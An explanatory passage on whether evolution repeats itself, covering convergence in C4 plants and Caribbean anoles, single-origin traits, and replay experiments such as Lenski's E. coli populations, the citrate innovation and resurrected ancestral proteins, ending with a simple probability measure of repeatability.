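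The denominator, the number of lineages that faced the same conditions, is hard to count. It depends on how "the same conditions" is defined, and a definition that requires the trait to have been useful may exclude lineages that failed to evolve it. Five hundred closely related species also shouldn't be counted as 500 separate trials, since they may all lack the trait because of something they inherited from one ancestor.

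### C4 plants

Plants offer a better sample. In ordinary photosynthesis, an enzyme called rubisco captures carbon dioxide, but it sometimes captures oxygen instead, and the plant then uses energy to correct the error. The problem gets worse in heat. C4 plants, such as maize, first use a different enzyme to capture carbon dioxide in an acid with four carbon atoms, which gives them their name. They then usually move the acid to inner cells and release the carbon dioxide around the rubisco there. This concentrates the gas, so the plant can keep its pores narrower and lose less water.

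Botanists count more than sixty origins of C4 photosynthesis. Blount and colleagues report that C4 plants, and plants that use CAM, a related system for taking in carbon dioxide at night, almost always belong to lineages that now live in arid or semi-arid places. This association is better evidence for selection than the count alone, because there is no obvious reason why the same chemistry would keep appearing in dry habitats by coincidence.

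The grasses also give a rough idea of how often C4 did not evolve. Most of the family belongs to two large branches with similar numbers of species. All of the twenty or so origins of C4 in grasses are in one branch, while the other includes wheat, rice and bamboo. A single rate of C4 evolution for all grasses would therefore be misleading, because C4 seems to have depended on something that only one branch had. However, the branch without C4 tends to live in cooler places, so the two did not face identical conditions.

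C4 photosynthesis is also a single solution only when described broadly. All C4 plants use the same first enzyme, but lineages differ in which enzyme releases the carbon dioxide and in how their cells are arranged, and a few species carry out the whole process inside a single cell.

### Anoles and the chance baseline

Some lineages will resemble each other by chance if there are enough species. In *Is convergence surprising?*, Stayton simulated evolution in which traits changed at random, without selection, and found that some distant relatives still end up alike if the sample is large enough. He published the full study in 2008, and Ingram and Mahler cite it in *SURFACE* for the finding that this incidental convergence can be considerable, especially when researchers measure only a few traits.

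Chance matches between species become rarer as more traits are compared. A hundred species make 4,950 pairs. If leg length is divided into ten equally common size classes and the species fall into them at random, roughly 495 pairs will match. If a match requires the same class in five unrelated traits, the expected number of matching pairs falls to about 0.05. Real traits are seldom unrelated, since a bigger lizard has longer legs and a longer tail, so five measurements may provide only as much evidence as two or three unrelated ones. Common ancestry also makes species resemble each other without convergence.

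The most careful test against this baseline used the *Anolis* lizards of the Greater Antilles. Biologists recognise six types that recur from island to island, which they call "ecomorphs". Ingram and Mahler give two reasons why a test should not start from these types. Researchers who choose species because they look alike, and leave out the ones that fit no type, will exaggerate the convergence. And if body shape helped define the types, finding that their members share a body shape is partly circular.

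In *Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations* (2013), Mahler, Ingram and colleagues therefore ignored the types and used all the species they could measure, 100 of the 119 on the four islands according to UC Davis' *Lizards show evolution's predictability*. They recorded body size, limb and tail length, the number of sticky toe scales and other traits that affect how a lizard lives. Losos, one of the team, described two tests in *Replaying The Tape Of Life* (2013), a post on Anole Annals, a blog run by anole researchers. In one, the team found each species' closest match in shape on another island and averaged the distances. The average was much smaller than in simulations of evolution by chance.

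The other test estimated the adaptive landscape using the SURFACE method. It treats evolution along each branch of the family tree as a random walk with a pull towards an optimum:

d*X* = α(θ − *X*)d*t* + σd*B*

Here *X* is the trait, θ is its optimum, α is the strength of the pull toward it, and σ scales the random changes d*B*. A program starts with one optimum for the whole tree and adds shifts to new optima, one at a time, as long as each improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. It then tries merging the optima in pairs. If one shared optimum fits two lineages on different islands nearly as well as two separate ones, the program counts the lineages as convergent.

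This procedure finds some convergence even in data that contain none, so its results need to be compared with those from many data sets simulated without convergence. It found far more convergence in the real anole data than in the simulated data.

Some anole types are also missing from some islands. Six ecomorphs on four islands make 24 possible combinations. According to Anole Annals, Jamaica has no grass-bush anoles, and neither Jamaica nor Puerto Rico has trunk anoles, so evolution filled 21 of the 24. That rate is impressive, but it is biased upwards because biologists drew up the list of types from lizards that exist. Other forms live on only one island, such as a leaf-litter species on Hispaniola and a group of large, snail-crushing anoles on Cuba that look like chameleons. Mahler and colleagues concluded that the area available to a lineage affects its ability to reach new adaptive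 peaks, which is consistent with the extra forms on the larger islands.

The result is limited as evidence in two ways. The optima are inferred from the lizards' shapes, and nobody measured the fitness of each shape on each island. Beating a random walk also rules out coincidence but not inherited tendencies, because lizards that share a way of developing might vary in the same directions. The zoologist Dolph Schluter said in National Geographic's *Lookalike Lizards and the Predictability of Evolution* (2013) that the anoles are among the best evidence that evolution repeats itself, at least when it begins with similar ancestral material. The result of 21 out of 24 can't be assumed to hold for lineages less alike than anoles.

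The match in body shape, including limbs and toes, does not appear to extend to the lizards' proteins. Anole Annals' *Phenotypic convergence is not mirrored at the protein level* (2020) summarises a comparison of the genomes of 12 convergent anole species. The researchers found no evidence that the species had converged on the same amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and no unusual convergence in how fast their genes had changed. The study covered only the parts of the genome that code for proteins, so the lizards may still share changes in the DNA that controls when and where genes are active.

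### Lineages that did not converge

Blount and colleagues describe several ways in which lineages can face the same challenge and evolve differently. Some plants deter grazing animals with thorns, others with poisons, and others by being hard to see. Woodpeckers and aye-ayes both dig grubs out of wood, but with different body parts. A lineage can also get stuck on a low peak of the adaptive landscape, where every path to a higher peak would first make it less fit.

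New Zealand is an example on a larger scale. It had no native land mammals apart from bats. If the environment determined which kinds of animals evolve, animals much like the usual mammals should have evolved there from whatever lineages were present. Instead the islands had moas and kiwis, flightless wrens, a flightless parrot, giant eagles, very large snails and crickets, and a bat that spends much of its time moving about on the ground. Blount and colleagues cite this as evidence against the suggestion that life on Earth-like planets would look much like life on Earth.

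New Zealand's animals resemble those elsewhere more in how they lived than in their bodies. Moas browsed on shrubs and trees as deer do, and a native bat hunts on the forest floor, as a shrew might elsewhere. New Zealand is therefore good evidence that different founders produce different bodies, but weaker evidence that they produce different ways of life. Its founders were also birds, bats and insects already specialised in other ways, so the islands show what evolution does from a different starting point, not whether the same starting point would give the same result.

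Some forms arose only once. Besides the platypus, Blount and colleagues list elephants, chameleons, kiwis, octopuses, humans and their extinct close relatives, and *Welwitschia*, a desert plant that grows only two leaves in its life. African and Asian elephants count as one case because both inherited the trunk from a common ancestor.

Which species belong on this list of unique cases depends on how they are described, as with the list of convergences, and a detailed enough description makes every species unique. Chameleons are on the list, but in a post for Anole Annals, Losos calls Cuba's snail-crushing anoles "chameleon döppelgangers", even though they lack the chameleon's long projectile tongue and grasping, mitten-like feet. Chameleons are unique if the description includes the tongue and feet, but not if it covers only a slow, big-headed lizard that creeps along branches.

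Comparing the lengths of the two lists cannot settle the matter, because neither is a random sample. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Replaying the tape of life*, Losos said it is "not useful just to keep adding to the two lists".

### What a single origin shows

A trait can be unique for reasons other than being improbable. Vermeij (2006), in *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, examined the claim that many major events in the history of life happened only once. He reviewed 23 innovations that biologists had thought unique, including the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, and another 55 that had evolved repeatedly, such as eyes, ears and the injection of venom. Live Science reported his main finding, that most of the unique innovations are more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones are much younger.

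Vermeij thought this pattern probably reflected lost evidence. The older an innovation is, the more likely it is that other lineages also evolved it but died out without leaving recognisable fossils. Any trait of the last common ancestor of all living things will look unique even if other lineages had evolved it too, because every living organism inherited it from that ancestor. Other genetic codes may have existed, for example, but the organisms that used them have no known descendants.

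*Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* summarises his conclusion that adaptation does not depend on past evolutionary events and that convergence has probably been frequent throughout the history of life. The argument about lost evidence is not enough to establish this. It is a good reason to give the 23 unique cases less weight, but if there is no trace of a second origin, there may simply not have been one. His numbers also don't measure repeatability, because they count the innovations he chose to review, not the lineages that had the chance to evolve them. Some of his unique cases, such as feathers and turtle shells, are far too recent for great age to explain their rarity.

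A trait that evolves early can also prevent similar traits from evolving later. Phototrophy, the ability to live on energy from light, evolved twice, once with chlorophyll and once with retinal, the pigment that opsins hold in animal eyes. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* argues that these two systems filled the available niches so thoroughly that they would have outcompeted any new system, which would have worked poorly at first. More speculatively, the paper suggests that the same might be true of the origin of life, or of cells with nuclei.

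If this is right, a single origin reveals very little about how likely a trait was to evolve. If a hundred lineages each had an even chance of evolving some trait while its niche was empty, and the first to do so shut out the rest, there would be one origin. With only a 1% chance each, there would probably still be one, and otherwise none. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* notes that biologists nonetheless generally take such singular events as signs of improbability.

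Blocking also complicates the denominator, because a lineage's failure to evolve a trait should count for less if an established competitor already fills the niche. How often incumbents block newcomers is an empirical question, but flight suggests that they don't always succeed. Pterosaurs were already flying when birds evolved, and birds were flying long before bats, though most bats hunt at night, when few birds are active.

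## What happened when biologists replayed evolution in the laboratory?

In laboratory experiments, unlike most comparisons between wild species, researchers know how many lineages had the chance to evolve a trait. A researcher who starts 12 identical populations in 12 identical flasks also knows how long each one had and what conditions it faced. But most of these experiments use microbes and test whether one species adapts to a new food or temperature in the same way each time, a much narrower question than whether vertebrates would evolve again. Replicate populations usually gain similar amounts of fitness, often through changes in the same genes but seldom through the same mutations. Occasionally one population evolves in a way that none of the others do.

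### Three designs

In the simplest design, the parallel replay, researchers start several identical populations, keep them in identical conditions and compare what evolves. Only chance can make the populations differ, so the design tests whether evolution is unpredictable even from identical starts. Retraining an AI system with new random seeds is a similar test.

An analytic replay restarts one population from samples that researchers froze at different points in its history. This works because many bacteria can be frozen and revived. Suppose a trait appears at generation 30,000. If clones (sets of genetically identical cells) from generation 5,000 evolve it again as often as clones from generation 25,000, nothing that happened in between affected its chances. If the later clones evolve it more often, some event in between raised the odds, and researchers can search for it. Blount and colleagues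 consider analytic replays the closest match to Gould's thought experiment.

In a historical difference experiment, populations first evolve apart, by chance or because the researchers put them in different environments. The researchers then move them all to the same new environment. If the populations become alike there, selection has overcome the effects of their separate histories. Some versions skip the first phase and start with strains collected from the wild. The *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean are a natural, uncontrolled version of this design.

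Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 studies covering 17 species of bacteria, viruses, and single-celled and multicellular organisms. Thirty-five studies used parallel replays, five analytic replays and 14 historical differences, and some used more than one design. Replicates tended to be most similar in fitness, and less similar in the traits and genetic changes behind it. There were exceptions, including experiments where the same genes mutated but the traits still varied.

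The survey cannot give an average figure for repeatability, because Blount and colleagues chose the studies for their variety and the experiments measured too many different things for a formal meta-analysis. Parallel replays, where the populations start identical, outnumber historical difference experiments by more than two to one, so a simple count of results would probably overestimate how well evolution repeats itself from different starting points.

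### Lenski's twelve populations

The best-known parallel replay began in February 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Every day, someone moves 1% of each population into a fresh flask of broth containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold and then run out of food. Because each cell divides in two, this takes about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100). Every 500 generations, or about 75 days, the team freezes a sample of each population. No bacteria arrive from outside and the strain does not exchange genes, so all new variation comes from mutation.

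All 12 populations have become much fitter in this environment, quickly at first and then more slowly, but without stopping. Researchers measure fitness by growing evolved bacteria in the same flask as the ancestor and comparing their growth rates. After 50,000 generations, a typical population grew about 70% faster than the ancestor. The cells in all 12 populations are also larger than the ancestor's. Mauger (2025), in *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU*, reports that the bacteria now start growing as soon as they reach fresh broth, whereas the ancestor took about an hour.

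The populations also tended to acquire mutations in the same genes. In 2016 Olivier Tenaillon and colleagues published an analysis of 264 genomes from the experiment. In the populations that had kept a low mutation rate, about half of the mutations that altered a protein were in 57 genes, which make up about 2% of the protein-coding DNA. But two populations with mutations in the same gene rarely had the same mutation.

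The populations differ in other ways. Half of them evolved defects in DNA repair, which greatly raised their mutation rates. Small differences in fitness have persisted between populations, which suggests to Blount and colleagues that they may be climbing different peaks of the adaptive landscape. Populations that perform almost equally well on glucose can perform very differently on other foods. Selection never acted on their growth on those foods, so mutations that were equally beneficial in the flask could affect that growth differently. Someone who studied the populations only in their usual broth would therefore think they were more alike than they are.

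Many populations also split into two or more lineages that lived together for thousands of generations, although Lenski's team had expected each beneficial mutation to spread until it eliminated its competitors. Biologists do not yet know whether these small ecosystems work the same way in each flask, and so whether they are one repeated result or several different ones.

The experiment moved to Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory at the University of Texas in 2022 and returned with him to Michigan State University in 2025. According to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *Return of the coli* (2025), the team restarted it on 10 September at 82,000 generations and froze the 82,500-generation samples that November. At the usual pace without interruptions, the count would have passed 84,000 in July 2026. Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations* lists one population as 2,500 generations behind the others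 and another as 500 behind because of past contamination.

Exact mutations seldom recur, but there is one recent exception. Six of the founding populations could use the sugar arabinose and six could not, because of a single difference in their DNA that researchers use to tell the two groups apart. *Ara+3: The Red Scare* (Morton, 2024) describes a population in which a mutation exactly reversed this difference, which nobody had seen before in the experiment. At 80,000 generations one colony on the test plate had the reversed type, by 80,500 about half did, and at 80,767 all 54 did.

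The mutation does not affect fitness in glucose broth, so it presumably spread because it happened to occur in cells with a useful mutation. This population has a high mutation rate, and Morton suggests that the site may be especially prone to mutate, or that other ways of disabling the gene do some harm. The population therefore ended up with the same DNA letter at that site as the other group of founders, although selection had not favoured the matching feature.

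### A hundred and fifteen populations in the heat

Twelve populations are too few to show how often a particular mutation recurs. In 2012 Tenaillon and colleagues reported a much larger parallel replay, in which they grew 115 populations of *E. coli* for 2,000 generations at 42.2°C, hot enough to slow the ancestor's growth. They then sequenced one clone from each population. Fitness at that temperature had risen by about 40% on average, and the clones had 1,331 mutations in total, an average of nearly 12 each.

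The populations had more in common when they were compared at broader levels. On average, two populations shared roughly 3% of their exact mutations, about 20% of their mutated genes, and about 30% when the team grouped genes whose products work together. Someone who had studied 114 of the populations could have been confident that the 115th would adapt to heat, and could have listed the genes most likely to be involved, but would have been unlikely to predict its exact mutations.

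Many populations had mutations affecting RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. Others had mutations in *rho*, a gene whose protein stops the copying, but few had both. This is probably because of epistasis, with each mutation making the other less useful, so that whichever arose first made the population more likely to follow one of at least two genetic routes. The populations started out identical, so chance alone must have determined which route each one took, though the route made little difference to fitness.

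Replicate populations occasionally differ in their traits as well as their genes. Blount and colleagues cite an experiment in which Sinéad Collins and Graham Bell grew algae under raised levels of carbon dioxide and saw two starkly different responses among only five populations.

### Repeated histories

Evolution can be contingent and still repeat itself across populations, because a mutation that depends on an earlier one can appear in nearly every population as long as the earlier one does too. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) provides an example. The researchers grew populations in rich broth and then left them without new food for six years, sequencing hundreds of clones along the way. The same genes mutated repeatedly across populations, and even the pattern of coexisting lineages was similar. Yet about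 a third of the repeatedly mutated sites were statistically associated with mutations at another site, which suggests that some mutations helped only after others had occurred.

In a 2025 preprint, William DeWitt, Gabriel Victora and colleagues ran parallel replays of evolution in mice. When an animal's immune system meets a foreign molecule, the cells that make antibodies gather in clusters called germinal centres, where they mutate their antibody genes and compete. The cells whose antibodies bind best tend to multiply. The team followed more than a hundred of these clusters, all starting from cells with the same antibody gene, and found that the results were predictable even though selection in each round was imprecise. Some of the agreement between replays came from mutation bias rather than selection, because some positions in an antibody gene mutate far more often than others.

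Researchers can also replay evolution in software using digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional random errors and compete for processing time. The software lets researchers record every mutation in every ancestor. In 2003 Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used a system called Avida, which gave programs extra processing time for performing logical operations on numbers. The hardest operation, called "equals", compares two numbers digit by digit, and no single mutation could produce it from the ancestor.

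Of 50 populations that began with the same ancestor, 23 evolved "equals". When the researchers rewarded only "equals" and not the simpler operations, none of another 50 populations evolved it. The 23 successful populations evolved different programs by different routes, and no particular simpler operation was essential. Some mutations on the way to "equals" were harmful when they first appeared, so selection could easily have removed them.

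These results show that an outcome can depend on having some intermediate steps without depending on any one of them. They also show that the environment strongly affects repeatability, since changing the rewards reduced the success rate from 46% to zero. But the researchers chose the original rewards so that simple operations would be useful on the way to complex ones, so the results don't show how often nature provides similar intermediate steps.

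### The population that learned to eat citrate

Lenski's broth contains citrate, the acid in orange juice, because it helps bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* can use citrate as food when there is no oxygen, but almost never when oxygen is present, and microbiologists partly define the species by this inability. The flasks held far more citrate than glucose, but the bacteria could not eat the citrate because oxygen was present.

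In January 2003, after about 33,000 generations, Tim Cooper found one of the 12 flasks much cloudier than the rest. Some of its bacteria had begun to live on citrate, which allowed the population to grow several times larger. Researchers later found a much weaker form of the ability in frozen samples from about 31,500 generations. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) reports that no other population in the experiment had evolved the ability to live on citrate by early 2025.

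One success in 12 populations could be explained in at least two ways. The trait may have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any flask at any time, and this population was lucky. Or it may have required several mutations, and only this population had accumulated the early ones. Selection would not have favored those early mutations for their role in using citrate, because they gave no access to it until the last one arrived.

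Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations with the first analytic replays. Blount revived clones from throughout the population's history and let them evolve again. The work took most of three years and more than 40 trillion cells, he later wrote in *American Scientist*. The ability to eat citrate evolved again 17 times, always from clones of generation 20,000 or later. The later clones also mutated to citrate use at a much higher rate than the ancestor, whose rate was too low to measure. Something that happened before generation 20,000 had made the trait more likely.

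Late clones were more likely to evolve the trait, but most attempts with them still failed, and the 17 successes came from only 13 of the 270 clones he tested. The outcome was therefore contingent in both of the senses Beatty found in Gould. The population's chances of evolving the trait depended on its earlier history, and even with the right history it might not have done so.

### How the bacteria did it

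In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012), Blount, Barrick and colleagues sequenced 29 clones from this population to find the mutations responsible. *E. coli* already has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but it is inactive when oxygen is present. At about 31,000 generations, a cell accidentally duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters containing *citT*. This placed the second copy next to a promoter (a DNA sequence that switches on the gene after it) that works when oxygen is present.

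To check this explanation, the team inserted the new arrangement into a clone that could not eat citrate, and the clone gained the ability, but only very weakly. After the glucose ran out, the altered bacteria took more than 60 hours to begin growing on citrate, whereas transfers in the long-term experiment happened every 24 hours. They still had a 1% advantage over their parent in the experiment's usual conditions. Further copies of the arrangement strengthened the trait, and a clone given many copies at once grew about as well on citrate as the evolved bacteria of generation 33,000.

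The early, enabling mutations were harder to identify because they had no obvious effect, so the team placed the 13 successful clones on the population's family tree. Three main lineages had coexisted since before generation 20,000, and the citrate eaters came from the third. In the replays, 8 of the 37 clones from that lineage succeeded (22%), compared with 4 of the 152 from the other two (3%). The difference is too large to attribute to chance. Since all three lineages had some successes and the ancestor had none, the team inferred at least two enabling mutations, one before the lineages split and one later, in the third.

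The researchers also considered whether the earlier mutations only made the duplication more likely. If so, the resulting DNA arrangement should have worked equally well in any clone. They gave many copies of it to the ancestor and to clones from each lineage. All of them grew on citrate, but the ancestor and the clones from the first two lineages grew poorly. So at least part of the effect was epistasis, meaning that the same new DNA did more for cells that already had the earlier mutations.

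That history involved acetate, the acid in vinegar. Bacteria that had evolved to quickly eat glucose leaked acetate, and other cells in the flask evolved to live on it. Cells process acetate and citrate through the same chain of reactions, so bacteria that had become better at using acetate also happened to be better prepared for citrate. Erik Quandt and colleagues found that removing one of these acetate mutations from the early citrate eaters made access to citrate harmful to them. Some of the other 11 populations had acquired one or two of the earlier acetate adaptations, but none had also acquired this one.

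Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that the odds of evolving citrate use had not risen steadily. Eating citrate would have been slightly useful to the original ancestor. But in the early generations, mutations that improved growth on glucose gave far larger benefits, and bacteria with those mutations would have outcompeted any rare citrate eater. The glucose mutations then changed the bacteria's metabolism so that using citrate became harmful, until the acetate adaptations made it useful again. By then, large improvements on glucose had become scarce, so a cell with a small advantage could last long enough for its descendants to improve.

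Once the weak ability existed, any mutation that strengthened it was immediately useful, so ordinary selection accumulated such mutations. An outcome that was extremely improbable at generation zero was probably close to certain by generation 32,000.

The replayed bacteria also repeated the original result only approximately. Fewer than half of the mutants the team analysed had a duplication like the first one. In about a third, a mobile piece of DNA had landed near the transporter gene and switched it on, and the rest had various other changes. Among successful replays, the result repeated well if it is described as turning on *citT* in the presence of oxygen, but not if it is described as a particular mutation.

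### An extinction that did not repeat

The citrate eaters coexisted with bacteria that lacked the trait for more than 10,000 generations. The bacteria without the trait lived on glucose and on substances that the citrate eaters released. They then died out, but their extinction alone does not show that the citrate eaters had evolved into superior competitors.

Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) tested that story in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* by restarting the mixed population from two frozen samples, one taken within 500 generations of the extinction. They ran 20 replicates from each sample for 500 generations, and the non-eaters survived in every one. The non-eaters could even re-establish themselves in the later population from which they had disappeared. Chance in sampling could not explain the loss either, because the flask had held thousands of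 them at each transfer. The team concluded that an unnoticed laboratory disturbance had probably killed them.

This is Gould's problem with the Burgess Shale on a small scale. Anyone who knew only which lineages survived would have credited the winners with better design. The researchers could replay the evolution, and they found that this explanation was probably wrong. Their result shows how easily a plausible account of superiority can be mistaken. It does not show that the Cambrian extinctions were accidental, because palaeontologists cannot replay them.

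### Was the citrate trait rare only because of the experiment?

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that the 15-year wait was "an artifact of the experimental conditions". In Lenski's flasks, bacteria that cannot eat citrate still get glucose every day, so a mutant that can eat citrate has to compete with them. Van Hofwegen and colleagues instead used direct selection, in which only the desired mutant can grow. They left *E. coli* in broth where citrate was the only food, or where a trace of glucose or glycerol supported about six generations of growth before running out.

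They isolated 46 independent citrate-eating mutants. The first mutations appeared after as few as 12 generations, and improved versions appeared within 100. The genetic changes were similar to those in Lenski's population, with extra copies of *citT* and a new promoter to switch it on. A strain without *citT* never produced a citrate-eating mutant.

Most of the mutants came from other strains of *E. coli*, but several came from the ancestor of Lenski's populations. One of these arose in 63 days in a broth with the same concentrations of glucose and citrate as Lenski's. The main difference was that the researchers transferred the bacteria weekly instead of daily. At about six generations a week, the mutant took fewer than 60 generations to appear, compared with more than 31,000 in Lenski's experiment.

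The weekly transfers probably made a great difference. The engineered bacteria of 2012 needed more than 60 hours without glucose before they began to grow on citrate. Daily transfers gave them fresh glucose long before that, whereas weekly transfers left several days when only they could grow. In a commentary published with the paper, John Roth and Sophie Maisnier-Patin also attributed the long delay to intermittent selection, which favoured citrate eaters only briefly each day.

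Blount's team replied that the new mutants did not refute their claim. In their 2018 review, Blount and colleagues pointed out that isolating the mutants had required prolonged, intense and focused selection. Blount had written in American Scientist that such selection was utterly unlike what *E. coli* normally meets in the laboratory or in nature. The team had argued only that the trait depended on what came before it in their experiment, not that it was impossible without 20,000 generations of preparation.

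The wait did depend on the conditions, and Van Hofwegen and colleagues were right that the ancestor could evolve the trait quickly in a suitable environment. This rules out the stronger claim that *E. coli* needed one particular history to eat citrate at all. But intermittent selection cannot by itself explain why later clones evolved the trait more often than earlier ones in the replays, because both faced the same conditions. In two of Blount's three replay experiments, the bacteria spent weeks on plates where citrate was the main food, and the later clones still had the advantage. Intermittent selection also cannot explain why one flask differed from the other 11, since all 12 had the same transfers.

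Van Hofwegen and colleagues also wrote that the long-term experiment negates Gould's theory, since 11 of the 12 populations had followed similar genetic paths. Minnich and Hovde later explained that the claim referred to Lenski's own early interpretation, from before the citrate eaters appeared. They also objected to calling the citrate eaters a new species and stressed that no new gene function had evolved, because the transporter already existed. Blount's team does not dispute the second point, and its own genetic analysis attributes the trait to an existing gene under new control.

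### Starting from different histories

Evolution is most likely to repeat itself when replicate populations start out identical. In 1995, Michael Travisano and colleagues tried a harder case, starting from populations that had already evolved separately. They took one clone from each of Lenski's 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each clone, and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose. Blount and colleagues describe the experiment as the first of its kind to measure the effect of history explicitly.

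This arrangement makes it possible to separate history from chance. The final fitness of the *j*th population founded from clone *i* is

*w*ᵢⱼ = μ + *H*ᵢ + *C*ᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average across the populations, *H*ᵢ is how much populations from clone *i* differ from that average, and *C*ᵢⱼ is how much one population differs from the others founded from the same clone. *H* varies a lot between clones if history matters, and *C* varies a lot within them if chance matters. Adaptation raises μ during the experiment. Researchers measure each population several times so that they do not mistake measurement error for chance.

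The clones had all adapted to glucose in the same way, but at the start they differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose. After 1,000 generations, these differences had mostly disappeared. The clones that started badly had improved most, and adaptation had a much larger effect than history or chance. History and chance had a much stronger influence on cell size, which was only weakly related to fitness.

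Even within one experiment, whether the effects of history persisted depended on the trait measured. Selection had erased the differences that affected fitness but left many that did not. The clones were also very close relatives that had evolved separately for only 2,000 generations, all in the same environment.

Later experiments of this kind gave mixed results. One study evolved 230 yeast strains from a cross between two very different parents and found that adaptation strongly tended to erase their initial differences in fitness. But *E. coli* strains taken from different host animals adapted to glucose broth at different rates, and not simply because some were better suited to it at the start. Two closely related strains of a virus also differed in how much further they could adapt, because earlier evolution had left them in different parts of the adaptive landscape. Blount and colleagues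 tentatively conclude that selection is less able to make populations converge the longer they have been apart or the more their past environments have differed.

Replicate populations usually reach similar fitness through mutations in different genes, but *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* (2016) reports an exception. The researchers let populations of *E. coli* adapt to four different environments for 1,000 generations, then moved them all to a fifth for another 1,000. History affected growth rate and fitness at the end of the experiment, but it had no detectable effect on which genes mutated in the second phase. Mutations in the same gene may have different effects in cells with different histories, so populations can mutate the same genes and still perform differently.

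### Resurrected proteins

Experiments on proteins can come closer than bacterial experiments to showing what happens when lineages evolve separately for hundreds of millions of years. Biologists can infer the sequence of an extinct protein by comparing its modern descendants, then make the protein and test it. Eric Ortlund, Joseph Thornton and colleagues used this method on the glucocorticoid receptor, a protein that helps bony vertebrates respond to stress. About 440 million years ago, the receptor's ancestor responded to several hormones, but by about 420 million years ago it had evolved the modern receptor's specific response to the hormone cortisol.

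Five mutations accounted for the new selectivity. But when the researchers put all five into the older protein, it stopped responding to any hormone. The five worked only with three other mutations, which had arisen earlier or in the same period and had no effect on hormone sensitivity by themselves. *Replaying Evolution*, Blount's article in American Scientist, compares these three to the enabling mutations in the citrate population. In both cases, selection could not have favored the mutations for the change they later made possible. The three may have spread by chance or because of some unrelated benefit.

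The reconstruction shows that the path evolution took was contingent, but not how often other paths would have led to the same function. To find that out, researchers have to let ancestral proteins evolve again. Victoria Xie, Thornton, Bryan Dickinson and colleagues did this in 2021, in *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*. They worked with a family of proteins that help control whether an animal cell lives or dies by binding to other proteins. Some members of the family bind two particular partners, and others bind only one of them.

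The team reconstructed ancestral proteins from several points in the family's history and selected them in the laboratory to gain or lose binding to one of those partners, changes like those that had occurred during animal evolution. They put each protein's gene into a virus that infects bacteria and arranged for the virus to multiply well only if the protein bound in the required way. Because they ran several replicates from each ancestor, they could separate the effects of chance and history, much as Travisano had. They compared the mutations that evolved, whereas Travisano had compared fitness.

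Chance was important from every starting point, because many different sets of mutations could produce the required binding. Replicates from one ancestor therefore shared some mutations but not others. History made little difference between closely related ancestors, but its effect grew steadily with evolutionary distance until it outweighed chance. The most distantly related proteins evolved almost no mutations in common, even under the same strong selection, because changes accumulated over long periods had altered which mutations would work.

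This is some of the most direct evidence that shared ancestry accounts for part of the repeatability that biologists observe among close relatives. However, it concerns exact mutations, which seldom matched even among Lenski's initially identical populations. The proteins were much more alike in function, since selection could produce the required binding from different ancestors through different mutations. The experiment therefore supports Gould on the details of protein sequences but is compatible with Conway Morris's claim that many evolutionary paths lead to few outcomes. It also tested only one family of proteins, for a function that the researchers specified in advance, whereas in nature a lineage with a different history might have evolved to do something else.

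## Why does evolution repeat itself in some cases and not in others?

How often evolution repeats itself depends largely on how many good solutions a problem has, how rugged the adaptive landscape is, which mutations are likely to arise, and how much history the lineages share. Each factor affects the odds that a population will adapt in one way rather than another. One can use those odds to calculate how often two populations will adapt in the same way.

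### Calculating repeatability

Suppose a population can adapt in several ways and takes option *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. A second population with the same starting point and conditions has the same odds. The chance that both take option *i* is *p*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ, so the chance that they agree, whichever option it is, is

*R* = Σ *p*ᵢ²

With four options that have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, *R* = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30.

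Now suppose that the options are four mutations, the first two in one gene and the last two in another. A biologist who records only the gene sees two options, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and *R* rises to 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. If all four mutations produce the same function, a biologist who records only the function sees one option, so *R* = 1. The populations are the same in all three cases, so repeatability is defined only for a chosen level of description. Two biologists could correctly report 30% and 100% for the same experiment if one recorded mutations and the other recorded functions.

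Merging options can only raise the probability that two populations match. If two options have probabilities *a* and *b*, merging them replaces *a*² + *b*² with (*a* + *b*)². This adds 2*ab*, the chance that the populations took different options that now count as the same. This is why the *E. coli* populations that Tenaillon's team grew at high temperature had more in common by gene than by mutation. A high probability at a broad level is therefore not impressive by itself, since any outcomes will match if the description is vague enough.

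Agreement among many populations is much stronger evidence than agreement between two. The probability that *k* populations all take the same option is the sum of each option's probability raised to the power *k* (Das and Krug 2022, *Unpredictable repeatability in molecular evolution*). In the example above, three populations would all take the same option 10% of the time, and twelve would do so about once in 58,000 tries. Das and Krug also use 1/*R* as an effective number of options. Here it is about 3.3, so the four unequal options are as repeatable as 3.3 equally likely ones.

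### The number of good solutions

If *n* solutions are equally likely, *R* is 1/*n*, so more solutions mean less repetition. But some useful mutations give a larger advantage than others. Most useful mutations die out by chance while only a few individuals carry them. *Population Genetics and Evolution* (Krug, 2018) shows that a mutation's chance of surviving this stage and taking over a large population is roughly proportional to its advantage, as long as the advantage is small. A mutation with a 2% advantage is therefore about twice as likely to be the first to take over as one with a 1% advantage.

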